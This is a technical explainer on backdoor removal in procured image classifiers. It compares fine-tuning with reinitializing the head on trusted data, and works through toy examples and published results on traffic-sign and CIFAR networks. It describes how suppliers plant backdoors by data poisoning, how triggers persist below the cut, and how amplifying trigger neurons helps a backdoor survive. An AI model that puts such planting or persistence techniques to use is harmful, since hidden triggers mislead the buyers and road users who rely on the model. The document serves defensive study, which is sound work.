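# Reinitializing and retraining the upper layers of a procured network on trusted data

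## What is replaced, what is kept, and what the buyer hopes to gain

A backdoor is behavior hidden in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern or a word. Whoever trains the network can plant one, and the network will still pass ordinary tests because their inputs do not contain the trigger. A buyer who distrusts the supplier can keep the network's lower layers, discard one or more upper layers, and train replacements on trusted data. This costs far less than training a whole network, but it removes only some backdoors.

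Suppose a road agency has acquired a traffic-sign classifier from an outside firm. The agency has the network's weights and a few thousand photographs of signs that its own staff took and labeled, but it has never seen the firm's training images. Many organizations are in this position. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes buyers who take models from vendors or open repositories with little or no view of the data and process behind them. It is the final report of a program on backdoors at IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community.

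### Layers, features and the head

A classifier of this type passes an image's pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero. Layer i computes aᵢ = r(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where aᵢ₋₁ is the previous layer's output, r is the nonlinear step, and Wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and constants set by training. The entries of aᵢ are the layer's activations. In image networks, the early layers tend to pick out edges and patches of color, which later layers combine into shapes.

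The head is the network's last layer or last few layers. It turns the activations from the layers below into one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. The layers that the buyer keeps are the feature extractor, and their output for an image is a vector z, called the image's features. If the head is a single layer, the score of class c is a weighted sum of the features plus a bias, w_c · z + b_c.

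The boundary between the extractor and the head is partly a matter of convention. The sign detector used in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, then two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each, then an output layer. One could reasonably call either the output layer alone or all three top layers the head. The same ambiguity arises in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) with VGG19, an image network whose classifier has more than one linear layer. A safer term is the cut, the point in the network above which the buyer discards the supplier's weights.

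### What a backdoor does to the numbers

Gu and colleagues built a backdoor much like the one the road agency has to fear. Their detector classifies US signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive, was speed limit. On signs without the square, the backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

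The first of those figures is clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The 90.3% is an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Definitions of attack success rate vary a little. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) count only inputs whose true class is not the target. Otherwise, a harmless and accurate classifier with ten equally common classes would show a rate of about 10%, because it would correctly label the inputs that belong to the target class.

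An attack success rate means little without the rate for a clean network on the same triggered inputs. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks on malware detectors, including one that builds its trigger from the features that weigh most heavily in a detector's decision. That trigger can reach a success rate of up to 90% on a network that never trained on a poisoned sample.

The agency can measure only clean accuracy. It does not know the trigger, so it cannot add it to its test images, whereas researchers can report attack success rates because they planted the backdoors themselves. Clean accuracy will not reveal the backdoor. Gu and colleagues model a user who accepts a network if its accuracy on held-out images reaches some threshold. Their backdoored network with a flower as its trigger scored 90.2% on clean signs, slightly better than the network without a backdoor, so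 any threshold that accepted the network without a backdoor would also have accepted the backdoored one.

### The procedures

The buyer can reinitialize each of the supplier's weights, which means replacing its value with a random number before training starts, or freeze it, which means leaving it unchanged while other weights train. The buyer can also start from the supplier's value and train the weight further on the trusted data.

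Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, defined four procedures that combine these choices. They deliberately planted a backdoor as a watermark, so that a supplier could later prove ownership, and tested whether a customer could train it away. A watermark present from the start of training survived all four procedures. The same definitions apply to a hostile backdoor. A fifth procedure reinitializes several upper layers instead of one. Min and colleagues introduced the variant in the last row of the table, which reinitializes the head but never trains it.

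| Procedure | Last layer | Upper layers beneath it | Lower layers | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the last layer | Supplier's weights, updated | Frozen | Frozen | FTLL; linear probing (LP) |
| Fine-tune all layers | Supplier's weights, updated | Supplier's weights, updated | Supplier's weights, updated | FTAL; vanilla or full fine-tuning (FT) |
| Reinitialize and train the last layer | Discarded; new weights trained | Frozen | Frozen | RTLL; linear probing with a new head |
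| Reinitialize the last layer, train all layers | Discarded; new weights trained | Supplier's weights, updated | Supplier's weights, updated | RTAL; FT-init |
| Reinitialize several upper layers | Discarded; new weights trained | Discarded; new weights trained | Frozen or updated, depending on the study | Re-init |
| Reinitialize the last layer and freeze it, train the rest | Discarded; new random weights frozen | Supplier's weights, updated | Supplier's weights, updated | FE-tuning |

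Linear probing means training only a linear head on frozen features, which fits both the first and third rows. Min and colleagues describe it as tuning the classifier on a frozen extractor. They mention resetting the head for some of their other procedures but not for this one, so their version belongs in the first row. "Re-init" is Zhang and colleagues' label for reinitializing some of the layers nearest the output while reusing the ones below. The label doesn't specify how many layers are reinitialized, so any result reported under it needs to include that number.

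A buyer who wants a different set of classes must replace the output layer, as Adi and colleagues point out about their third procedure. Gu and colleagues studied a user who adapts the US sign network, which has three classes, to Swedish signs, which fall into five. The user widens the output layer, trains all three fully connected layers from scratch and leaves the convolutional layers unchanged, which is the fifth procedure with a frozen lower part. The Swedish categories don't include "speed limit", the original target class, so the natural measure of harm is how far accuracy falls on triggered images. A buyer who keeps the supplier's classes can still test whether triggered stop signs are classified as speed limits.

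The word "retraining" is used in two ways. For Adi and colleagues it implies that the output layer starts from random weights, but elsewhere it often means only further training from the supplier's weights, which is fine-tuning. These are different tests of a backdoor. In a linear head, training changes each weight in proportion to the value of the feature it multiplies. If a feature is zero on every trusted image, fine-tuning leaves its weights at the supplier's values (ignoring weight decay, a common routine that shrinks all weights slightly at each step). Reinitializing overwrites those weights whatever the trusted images contain. So if a contractor tells the agency that it has "retrained the model on your data", the agency still has to ask whether the contractor reinitialized any weights first.

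### The buyer's position

Most experiments on this subject make the same assumptions about the buyer, and Nguyen and colleagues state them more fully than most. The buyer has full access to the network's internals and a small clean dataset with examples of every class. The buyer cannot access the supplier's training process or full training set, and does not know the trigger, how the supplier inserted the backdoor, or the poisoning rate, which is the share of the supplier's training examples that carry the trigger.

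Studies differ in how small the trusted dataset is. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Min and colleagues give the defender 2% of the training images, or 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues usually allow 10% of the training data and go down to 1%, just under a thousand samples. The road agency's few thousand photographs are in the same range, as are the 3,807 training images Zhang and colleagues had for a task with only two traffic signs. Adi and colleagues, by contrast, let the person attacking their watermark use as many examples and as many passes over the data as the original training had. That was sensible for a hard test of the watermark, but it assumes far more resources than the agency has.

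A buyer with enough data and computing power could more simply ignore the supplier's weights and train a network from scratch. Adi and colleagues concede that no backdoor can survive this, and they write a time limit into their formal definition of a persistent backdoor to exclude it. Replacing only the upper layers interests buyers who lack the resources to train from scratch. The lower layers hold most of what took a lot of data and computation to learn, and much of it (edges, textures, simple shapes) is useful for any image task. The buyer hopes that the link from trigger to target class sits in the upper layers, which take less data and computation to retrain.

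If that hope is right, the agency gets a network almost as accurate as the one it bought, and a yellow square on a stop sign affects it no more than it would affect a clean network. Reese and colleagues credit existing methods in general with much less. They regard complete removal as an unsolved problem. The methods their program tried could reduce the threat, but a defender could not be sure that nothing was left.

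All of this assumes that the trusted data is clean, meaning that it contains no triggers and no false labels. If some of the agency's stop signs already carried yellow squares and the label "speed limit", a new head trained on them would learn the backdoor again. Min and colleagues list the need for clean data as a limitation of their method, since a defender may not have any. Nguyen and colleagues suggest outside labeling as a check and leave the effect of poisoned tuning data to later work. From here on, the trusted data is clean unless otherwise noted.

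Clean data also has a drawback. It contains no correctly labeled stop signs with a yellow square, so the new layers can't learn from it that the square is irrelevant. A buyer who knew the trigger could make such images in an afternoon, but the agency doesn't know it and has to rely on the trigger losing its effect without any training against it.

### The question below the cut

The supplier's network can be written as h(g(x)), where x is an image, g is all the layers below the cut and h is all the layers above it. The buyer discards h and trains a new upper part, h′, on the trusted data. T(x) is the image x with the trigger added. If the lower layers stay frozen, the new network's output on a triggered image is h′(g(T(x))), so the trigger can affect the output only through g(T(x)). Zhang and colleagues similarly note that, for a linear classifier with given weights, the extractor's output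 determines the prediction. If training also updates the lower layers, g becomes g′, and the trigger can affect the output only through g′(T(x)).

Given a triggered stop sign, g might produce nearly the same features as for the plain sign, in which case almost no trace of the trigger reaches the new layers. It might leave most features unchanged and activate a few that respond only to the trigger. Or it might already produce the features of a speed-limit sign.

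Gu and colleagues found the second pattern in one of their US networks, where the trigger caused signs to be assigned to a random wrong class. Three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. After all three fully connected layers were replaced for the switch to Swedish signs, the same neurons still fired on triggered images because the weights below them had not changed. Whether this activity causes a wrong answer depends on the new layers. For any backdoor and any cut, the buyer therefore needs to know what the layers below the cut already compute from a triggered input.

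## Why a new head removes some backdoors and not others

The argument for replacing the head has three premises: a backdoor needs a rule that leads from the trigger to a label, that rule is in the head, and training a new head on clean data would not teach it the rule again. If all three are true, the road agency's new head will treat a yellow square like any other sticker.

Almost by definition, a backdoor needs a rule connecting the trigger to the network's output, because a trigger with no such connection can do no harm. It is less certain that this rule is located in the head. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) argues that the classifier matters more than the other layers, both for inserting a backdoor and for removing it, because a trigger changes the input only slightly and a classifier insensitive to such changes would lose the backdoor. Its method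 tunes only the last layer. But the supplier also trained the layers between the input and the head, and these can turn a few altered pixels into a large change in the features.

A fresh head usually won't relearn the rule, but there are exceptions, which an example with three features can show.

### A trigger with its own feature

Suppose the extractor gives every clean stop sign (class A) the features z = (1, 0, 0) and every clean speed-limit sign (class B) the features z = (0, 1, 0). The head is a single list of weights w with no bias, and it predicts B when the score w · z is positive. The supplier's head is (−1, 1, 1), so a clean A scores −1 and a clean B scores 1, and both are classified correctly. The yellow square adds 5 to the third feature. A stop sign with the square has features (1, 0, 5) and scores −1 + 5 = 4, so the head classifies it as a speed-limit sign.

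Here the extractor implements half of the rule by detecting the square, and the third weight implements the other half by connecting the square to class B. The supplier can add that weight without reducing accuracy on clean data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for linear classifiers. If the clean data have zero mean and zero variance along the direction of the poisoned example, the best classifier trained with that example gives the same answers on clean data as the best one trained without it. This is because the classifier splits into a benign part and a malicious part at right angles to each other, and only the benign part affects its answers on clean data.

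The room for such a part depends on how many directions the clean data leave unused. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines a memorization capacity, roughly the number of irrelevant sets a classifier can memorize on top of the true task. For linear classifiers in d dimensions whose clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least d − s. The agency's example has three dimensions and clean data in two of them, which leaves one for the supplier.

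Now the agency trains on its own photographs. Each weight changes in proportion to its feature, and the third feature is zero on every clean image, so fine-tuning the supplier's head leaves the third weight at 1. Fine-tuning may slowly make the first weight more negative, but that weight would have to fall from −1 to below −5 before the network labeled the triggered stop sign correctly.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, gave the same explanation for their results in real networks. Neurons that respond only to the trigger are dormant on clean inputs, so fine-tuning has "no incentive" to change their weights. Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5% on a spoken-digit recognizer, but only from 99.1% to 92.1% on a traffic-sign detector. The traffic-sign backdoor had no single target class, so its rate is the proportional loss of accuracy on triggered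 signs. On a face recognizer, fine-tuning reduced the rate from 100% to 0%, even though that network also had neurons that were dormant on clean faces. So the explanation can't be complete, and those neurons were probably less isolated than the third feature in the example.

Later defenses also address the failure of ordinary fine-tuning to remove backdoors. *BAN* (2024) attributes this failure to clean data not activating the backdoor, and adds noise to the neurons during tuning to activate it. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned on all the accessible clean samples to rule out a shortage of data as the cause. The tuned weights often stayed in a region where the backdoor still worked, and moving them further from their starting point helped.

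Reinitializing the head discards the supplier's weights in it. Suppose the new third weight starts at 0.01. Training on clean signs brings the other two weights to about −1 and 1 and leaves the third unchanged. The triggered stop sign now scores −1 + 5 × 0.01 = −0.95 and gets the label "stop". The extractor still detects the square, but the new head gives it almost no weight.

This depends on the size of the trigger's effect. If the square added 500 instead of 5, the same head would give −1 + 500 × 0.01 = 4 and again label the sign a speed-limit sign. If the third weight had started at −0.01, the score would be −6 and the label correct. The label now depends on a random initial weight that training did not change. If the initial weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, the error occurs whenever the third weight exceeds 0.002, which is about 42% of the time.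 With many classes, the network would tend to assign the sign to whichever class had the largest random weight, so the supplier would lose control over the target, but the agency's network would still misclassify the sign.

A buyer can avoid this dependence on random starting weights by starting a single linear head at zero. Weight decay also helps in principle. In the regularized loss that Peinemann and colleagues use, the gradient is the weight vector minus a sum over training examples. Along a direction that no example uses, the sum is zero, so each step shrinks the weight toward zero. A linear head trained to the optimum of that loss would have a third weight of zero whatever its starting value, so fine-tuning would remove this backdoor just as well as reinitializing does.

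Ordinary training is too short for weight decay to disable either backdoor. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, both common values, each step multiplies an unused weight by 0.99995. If the first weight stays at −1, one backdoor stops working when the fresh weight falls from 0.01 to 0.002, and the other when the supplier's weight falls from 1 to 0.2. Either fivefold reduction takes about 32,000 steps, which is more than 3,000 passes over 1,000 trusted images in batches of 100.

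Training the lower layers along with the new head may still leave a trigger's feature intact. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied a network with a linear extractor B and a linear head, fitted by squared error. Each row of the gradient for B is a weighted sum of training inputs, so if an input direction u is orthogonal to all of them, training doesn't change Bu, the extractor's response to u. A trigger along such a direction would keep the features that the supplier gave it, even if every layer trains. The result is exact only for linear extractors, and a yellow square on a real photograph is rarely orthogonal to every other photograph.

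### A trigger that imitates the target class

Now suppose the square turns a stop sign's features into (0, 1, 0), the features of a clean speed-limit sign. Both halves of the rule are then below the cut. The new head receives the same numbers for a triggered stop sign as for a real speed-limit sign, so any head that recognizes speed-limit signs will label the triggered stop sign as one. The head's initialization, its number of layers, and the number of clean photographs the agency trains it on make no difference. Even correctly labeled photographs of stop signs with the square would not help while the extractor stayed frozen, because the head would receive the same features with two different labels.

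Exact equality is not necessary. Take a real B example that the head scores correctly with margin m, meaning that B's score exceeds the best other score by m. Suppose the triggered features lie within a distance e of this example's features, and the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then B's lead on the triggered input is at least m − Le, and the network answers B whenever

m > L × e.

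For the fresh head (−1, 1, 0.01), L is the length of the weight vector, about 1.41, and m is 1 at the clean B, so any triggered input within about 0.7 of (0, 1, 0) gets the label B. A stop sign that the trigger moves to (0.3, 0.8, 0) is about 0.36 away, so the condition guarantees it a score of at least 0.49. Its actual score is 0.5.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves a version of this inequality for several classes. There, L bounds the change in the whole list of scores. A margin, the difference between two scores, can change by up to √2 times as much, so the distance has to be below m/(√2L). The paper uses the inequality to guarantee that small disturbances cannot change a correct label, but in a backdoored extractor the same inequality keeps the wrong label in place.

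The agency can measure m on its own speed-limit signs and calculate L for a linear head, but it can't measure e because it doesn't know the trigger. Scaling the weights doesn't help, because doubling them doubles both m and L, and only the ratio m/L, a distance in feature space, matters.

Closeness to a B example isn't enough by itself. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) studies a related attack, in which the attacker slips images into the victim's own training data to make one chosen image receive the wrong label. It gives an example of a linear classifier that labels the chosen image correctly even though the planted images are its nearest neighbors. In the inequality, m at those neighbors is too small. An attack can also succeed at a greater distance. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) explains that if a linear classifier assigns several points to a class,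 it also assigns every weighted average of them to that class, because the score of the average is the average of the scores. So triggered features in the middle of the speed-limit signs will get the speed-limit label even if no single sign is very near.

The trigger can also exaggerate the evidence for B without removing the evidence for A. Suppose the square adds its 5 to the second feature, so that the stop sign becomes (1, 5, 0). The fresh head gives it a score of −1 + 5 = 4, the same score the supplier's head gave when the 5 was on the third feature. The point is about 4.1 away from a clean B, much too far for the margin condition to apply, but the head still misclassifies it as B because it needs a positive weight on the second feature to recognize speed-limit signs.

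Liu and colleagues mention this possibility, noting that a backdoor can depend on how strongly neurons fire as well as on which ones fire. They also built networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons, about 3% of those in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign detector and 15% in the speech recognizer. Fine-tuning then reduced the attack success rate in the traffic-sign detector from 89.9% to 41.9%, a much larger drop than when the backdoor had its own neurons. This is likely because clean signs activate the shared neurons, which allows fine-tuning to change them. The speech recognizer showed no such benefit, and its attack success rate fell from 78% to 52%. Sharing neurons may therefore help a buyer who updates the lower layers, but it is a disadvantage for one who freezes them and replaces only the head.

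Both arrangements occur in practice. Min and colleagues saw that the features of triggered inputs were separate from the target class's features when 10% of the training examples carried the trigger, but mixed with them when 1% did.

### A trigger that weakens the evidence for the true class

Liu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor might also work through a trigger that switches off neurons that clean inputs switch on. Such a trigger may only suppress the features that identify a stop sign, without adding any evidence for class B.

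In the example, suppose the square reduces the first feature from 1 to 0.1. An ordinary stop sign then becomes (0.1, 0, 0) and scores −0.1 with a fresh head, so it is still labeled "stop", but only narrowly. A worn stop sign that slightly resembles a speed-limit sign might have the clean features (1, 0.3, 0). Without the square it scores −0.7, well within the "stop" range. With the square its features become (0.1, 0.3, 0) and it scores 0.2, so the network calls it a speed-limit sign. If the agency's network also had a class for warning signs, another worn stop sign might resemble a warning sign and be classified as one.

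The errors depend on what else is in each image, and the supplier has not chosen a target for them. If the trigger set all the features to zero, a linear head would have only its biases left and would assign every triggered sign to the class with the largest bias, which would often be a class that is common in the agency's own photographs.

An attack success rate that counts only one target class can miss most of this damage, because a replacement head could greatly reduce that rate and still fail to recognize triggered stop signs. Accuracy on triggered inputs is the better measure here, and it is close to what Liu and colleagues used for their traffic signs. The agency could reduce the damage by giving more weight to features that the trigger does not affect, but it cannot identify those features from its clean photographs.

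### Fine-tuning compared with a fresh start

Xu, Tao and colleagues, in *MEDIC*, compare old and new weights in a two-feature example. Positive examples have a strong feature z₁ between 0.1 and 1 and a weak feature z₂ between 0 and 0.1. Negative examples have the same ranges with the signs reversed. The label is the sign of w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. The backdoor turns positive examples into negative ones by setting one feature to a positive constant k.

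The trigger cannot work through z₁, because a head that is accurate on clean data gives z₁ a positive weight, so a positive z₁ counts toward the correct label. It has to work through z₂, and it needs w₂ to be negative. For example, the weights (1, −0.9) label every clean example correctly, but if the trigger sets z₂ to 2, a positive example scores z₁ − 1.8, which is negative for every possible z₁.

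On clean data, z₂ always has the same sign as the label, so training pushes w₂ upward. A head that starts at zero ends with two positive weights, and the trigger then adds to the evidence for the correct class. Fine-tuning starts with w₂ at −0.9 and has to raise it. The average size of z₂ is 0.05, compared with 0.55 for z₁, so at first w₁ grows about eleven times as fast as w₂. The head may fit the trusted data well before w₂ has moved far. Xu and colleagues conclude that training a new head guarantees removal of this kind of backdoor, whereas fine-tuning removes it only if w₂ changes enough.

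The guarantee relies on k being positive. Xu and colleagues justify this by assuming that triggered inputs look sufficiently different from ordinary examples of the target class. If k were strongly negative, z₂ would resemble an exaggerated example of the negative class, and the new head, with its positive w₂, would give the wrong answer. The assumption therefore excludes triggers that imitate the target class, which a new head fails to remove. For triggers with their own direction, the analysis supports reinitializing over fine-tuning, whether clean data use the feature a little or not at all.

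Their actual method goes beyond the head and trains a fresh copy of the whole network on a small clean dataset. The copy is trained to reproduce the supplied network's activations at the neurons that matter most for each clean image. Across nine types of attack, this reduced the average success rate to 8.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about 2%. When the copy had to match all neurons equally, the average success rate was 36%. Fresh weights gave incomplete protection when the copy was trained to match the supplied network's activations.

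### Nearly unused features and deeper heads

In real networks, features are rarely exactly zero on clean data, so training on trusted images changes the weights involved somewhat and can weaken a backdoor. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured a similar overlap in a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the directions in which backdoor training and clean training change the network's weights, and found angles between about 71 and 79 degrees. Complete independence would give 90. In one test, they trained the network on poisoned data for ten passes and then on clean data alone for a hundred. The attack success rate was still 100%, with a clean accuracy of 91%. A backdoor can therefore survive long clean training even when the two directions aren't completely independent. However, that test updated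 every layer from the backdoored weights, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor would survive a new head.

A new head can relearn part of the backdoor from clean data if that data slightly activates the trigger's feature. Suppose clean speed-limit signs have the features (0, 1, 0.02), perhaps because the supplier's training tied the third feature to that class. A head that starts at zero learns the third weight from the same images as the second, at 2% of the rate, and ends up with weights of roughly (−1, 1, 0.02). A trigger of 5 still fails, with a score of −0.9, but a trigger of 500 gives a score of 9, so the head assigns the stop sign to the supplier's chosen class on every run.

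Little variation on clean data combined with a large response to the trigger favors the supplier. According to Peinemann and colleagues, *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) found that when clean data follow a normal distribution, the most effective direction for a backdoor is the one in which the data vary least.

If the new head has several layers, the weights that connect an unused feature to its first layer still get no gradient, so they keep their random starting values. But the layers above them do train, and they respond to whatever those weights pass on. The buyer also can't set all the weights in such a head to zero at the start, because then its hidden layers would never learn.

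A random layer doesn't keep the trigger's direction separate either. Peinemann and colleagues extend earlier results on how wide layers with random weights change the angles between inputs when negative values are set to zero. Under their formula, two inputs at right angles come out about 71 degrees apart, so some of the units that respond to the trigger also respond to clean signs. The trained connections from these units then carry part of the trigger's effect to the layers above, with a sign and size that depend partly on the random weights. If the trigger imitates the target class exactly, the extra layers make no difference.

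## Image classifiers trained on poisoned data

A supplier can plant a backdoor by adding triggered images with chosen labels to the training data and then training as usual. Most of the researchers in this section did roughly that, without taking special steps to help the backdoor survive a new head. Attackers who build latent backdoors do take such steps, so that the backdoor doesn't depend on a particular head. Ordinary backdoors should therefore be the easiest for a buyer to remove.

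### From US signs to Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues measured how much of a backdoor remained after the user replaced all three fully connected layers to switch a network from US to Swedish signs. For comparison, they adapted an honest US network in the same way. They also made stronger versions of the backdoor by multiplying the incoming weights of the neurons that fire only on the trigger. This is the only deliberate attempt in this section to make a backdoor survive the replacement of the head.

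| Network adapted to Swedish signs | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons amplified 10 times | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, amplified 50 times | 62.4% | 34.3% |
| Backdoored, amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger lowered the clean network's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the unamplified backdoored network's by 13.3. It did not force a label chosen by the supplier, because the transfer seems to have started from the US network that gave triggered signs random wrong labels.

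The new layers undid most of the harm. On US signs, the random-label network had classified 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for an honest network. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differ, but the 61.6% achieved with the new layers is much closer to normal than 1.3%.

These results fit the case where the trigger has its own feature, since the trigger neurons were below the cut and still fired. Amplifying those neurons is like raising the trigger's effect from 5 to 500 in the three-feature example.

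Clean accuracy also fell as the amplification grew, so the amplified neurons must have also responded to some clean signs. At a factor of 20, the network was 4.4 points worse than the honest one on clean signs and 25.1 points worse on triggered ones. The road agency might not notice the 4.4-point loss, because it has no honest network to compare with.

The accuracy losses varied by class. On mandatory signs, the trigger reduced the unamplified backdoored network's accuracy from 69.0% to 46.7%, while the honest network's fell from 55.3% to 50.5%. On warning signs, the backdoored network lost 22.6 percentage points, but the honest one lost 17.3, so most of that loss had little to do with the backdoor.

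### A watermark under a new output layer

Adi and colleagues planted a watermark consisting of 100 abstract images, each assigned a random class. A marked network gives all 100 their assigned labels. An unmarked ResNet-18 does so for 7% of them when trained on CIFAR-10 and for 1% when trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Unlike images that carry the same sticker, the watermark images have no pattern in common, so the network has to memorize each one.

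The researchers planted the mark in two ways. They trained one network with the abstract images mixed into the training data from the beginning. They trained the other normally first, then continued training with the abstract images included. Both networks reached 100% on the marks and had nearly the same clean accuracy.

Marks planted from the start and marks added later differed once someone tried to remove them. Those planted from the start survived all four procedures, while those added later never did better and sometimes did much worse. The sharpest drop came on CIFAR-100, when the researchers reinitialized the output layer and trained all the layers.

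In a further experiment, the researchers put both kinds of mark in one network. They took a network marked from the start, added a second set of 100 abstract images, and trained on it for as many passes as on the first set. Fine-tuning all layers, with or without a new output layer, greatly reduced accuracy on the second set and slightly raised it on the first.

For a buyer, the most informative of the four procedures is training a new output layer on frozen lower layers. This discards the supplier's output weights, and the trusted data contains no abstract images. If the new layer still gives an abstract image its arbitrary label, the frozen layers must already produce features for it that resemble those of that class. This is the case of a trigger that imitates the target class. Adi and colleagues similarly suggest that the network may store the marks close to the ordinary training data.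 Early marks have an advantage plausibly because they influence every layer while its features are still forming, whereas a finished network can absorb new marks through smaller changes.

The road agency can't apply this result directly to a yellow square, because memorizing 100 separate images is a different task from responding to one pattern on any sign. Adi and colleagues also gave the person removing the marks as much data and training as the original network had, so a shortage of trusted data can't explain why the marks survived.

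They then tested transfer to other tasks. The owner verifies the mark by checking whether the network gives the abstract images their assigned labels, but a network with a new set of classes may be unable to give those labels. The researchers therefore saved the original output layer and put it back on top of the retrained lower layers for the check.

| Transfer (new output layer, all layers trained) | Marks recognized with the original output layer restored |
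|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 to STL-10 | 62% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 24% |

STL-10 is another ten-class set of photographs, and training on it lasted 20 passes. The 24% in the last row is also far above chance, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

These figures measure how much of the mark remains in the lower layers when tested with the old output layer, which the buyer threw away, so they are not attack success rates. An owner can use the old output layer to prove a theft, but an attacker who wants the agency's network to misread a stop sign has to fool the agency's new output layer. Still, if the agency keeps the same classes, features that the old layer classifies as "speed limit" may get the same label from the new one, since both layers have to recognize the same signs.

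The check would be meaningless for lower layers that the buyer had frozen, because restoring the old output layer would recreate the supplier's network. The researchers therefore left the two frozen procedures out of the transfer tests.

### The effect of the poisoning rate

Min and colleagues examined how the number of poisoned training images affects removal. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four attacks, all aimed at the same target class:

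- BadNet puts a small checkerboard in the corner of the image.
- Blended lays a faint cartoon picture over the whole image.
- SSBA adds an invisible pattern that differs from image to image.
- LC, the label-consistent attack, puts its trigger only on images that really belong to the target class, so none of the labels are false.

Their attack success rate gets close to zero in some tests, so it must leave out images whose true class is the target.

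When the supplier had poisoned at least 10% of the training images (5% for LC), linear probing cut every attack's success rate to below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. It worked better than fine-tuning the whole network. With less poisoned data, both methods failed. The table shows attack success rates in percent for poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, or roughly 500 and 250 images.

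| Attack and poisoning rate | Untreated | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | New head, all layers trained | New frozen head, extractor trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, 1% | 100 | 100 | 99.83 | 16.72 | 3.18 |
| BadNet, 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.07 | 79.32 | 7.41 |
| Blended, 1% | 98.12 | 98.98 | 82.36 | 61.23 | 8.50 |
| Blended, 0.5% | 92.46 | 93.72 | 75.99 | 49.80 | 6.48 |
| SSBA, 1% | 79.54 | 82.39 | 30.16 | 21.04 | 5.58 |
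| SSBA, 0.5% | 50.20 | 51.67 | 12.69 | 6.69 | 2.50 |
| LC, 1% | 99.16 | 99.98 | 94.83 | 89.86 | 64.97 |
| LC, 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.96 | 96.16 | 22.22 |
| Average | 89.94 | 90.91 | 74.36 | 52.60 | 15.11 |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.68 | 94.35 | 92.61 | 93.64 | 91.81 |

(The paper's text gives larger average improvements for the last two procedures than these figures support.)

Min and colleagues' linear probing seems to start from the supplier's head, so the agency can't use that column to predict what a fresh head would do. The table has no column for training a new head on a frozen extractor, the kind of replacement that takes the least compute.

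Reinitializing the head helped when every layer was trained, but the backdoor still worked. Full fine-tuning and the procedure in the next column differ mainly in how the head starts, and reinitializing it lowered the average attack success rate from 74% to 53% while keeping clean accuracy a point higher. Freezing the new head and training only the extractor lowered the success rate much further, but clean accuracy was about 3 points below that of the untreated network, and the LC attack still succeeded 65% of the time in one setting.

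Min and colleagues don't report accuracy on triggered images, so images that no longer receive the target class may still get a wrong label.

A lower poisoning rate can make a backdoor harder to remove, but it doesn't always. With a new head and all layers trained, LC's success rate rose from 60% to 90% to 96% as the poisoning rate fell from 5% to 1% to 0.5%, while SSBA's fell from 44% to 21% to 7%. SSBA was also weaker without retraining when fewer images were poisoned, with its success rate falling from 97% to 80% to 50%. So a supplier who poisons very little data risks planting a backdoor that often fails. BadNet didn't have this problem, because 250 poisoned images were enough for a success rate of 100%.

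### Separate and mixed features

Min and colleagues attribute the effect of the poisoning rate to the extractor. In their t-SNE plots of the Blended backdoor, the extractor kept triggered images apart from the target class at 10% poisoning but mixed them with it at 1%. t-SNE draws high-dimensional points on a plane, keeping close neighbors together where possible. Changing the head can separate the trigger from the target class at 10%, but at 1% the features themselves have to change.

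The mixed features match the case of a trigger that imitates the target class. The separate group is harder to reconcile with the three-feature example, where fine-tuning the supplier's head left the backdoor intact because clean images never activated the trigger's feature. Linear probing seems to have started from the supplier's head here too, yet it removed the backdoor.

The likely explanation is that points can form a separate group without having a separate feature. A ResNet-18's features are averages of non-negative activations, so clean images will give most of them some positive value. Training on clean images can therefore change the weights on all of those features, including the ones the trigger uses. Min and colleagues also used learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7 for linear probing, at least ten times their rates for full fine-tuning, which let the head move far from its starting point.

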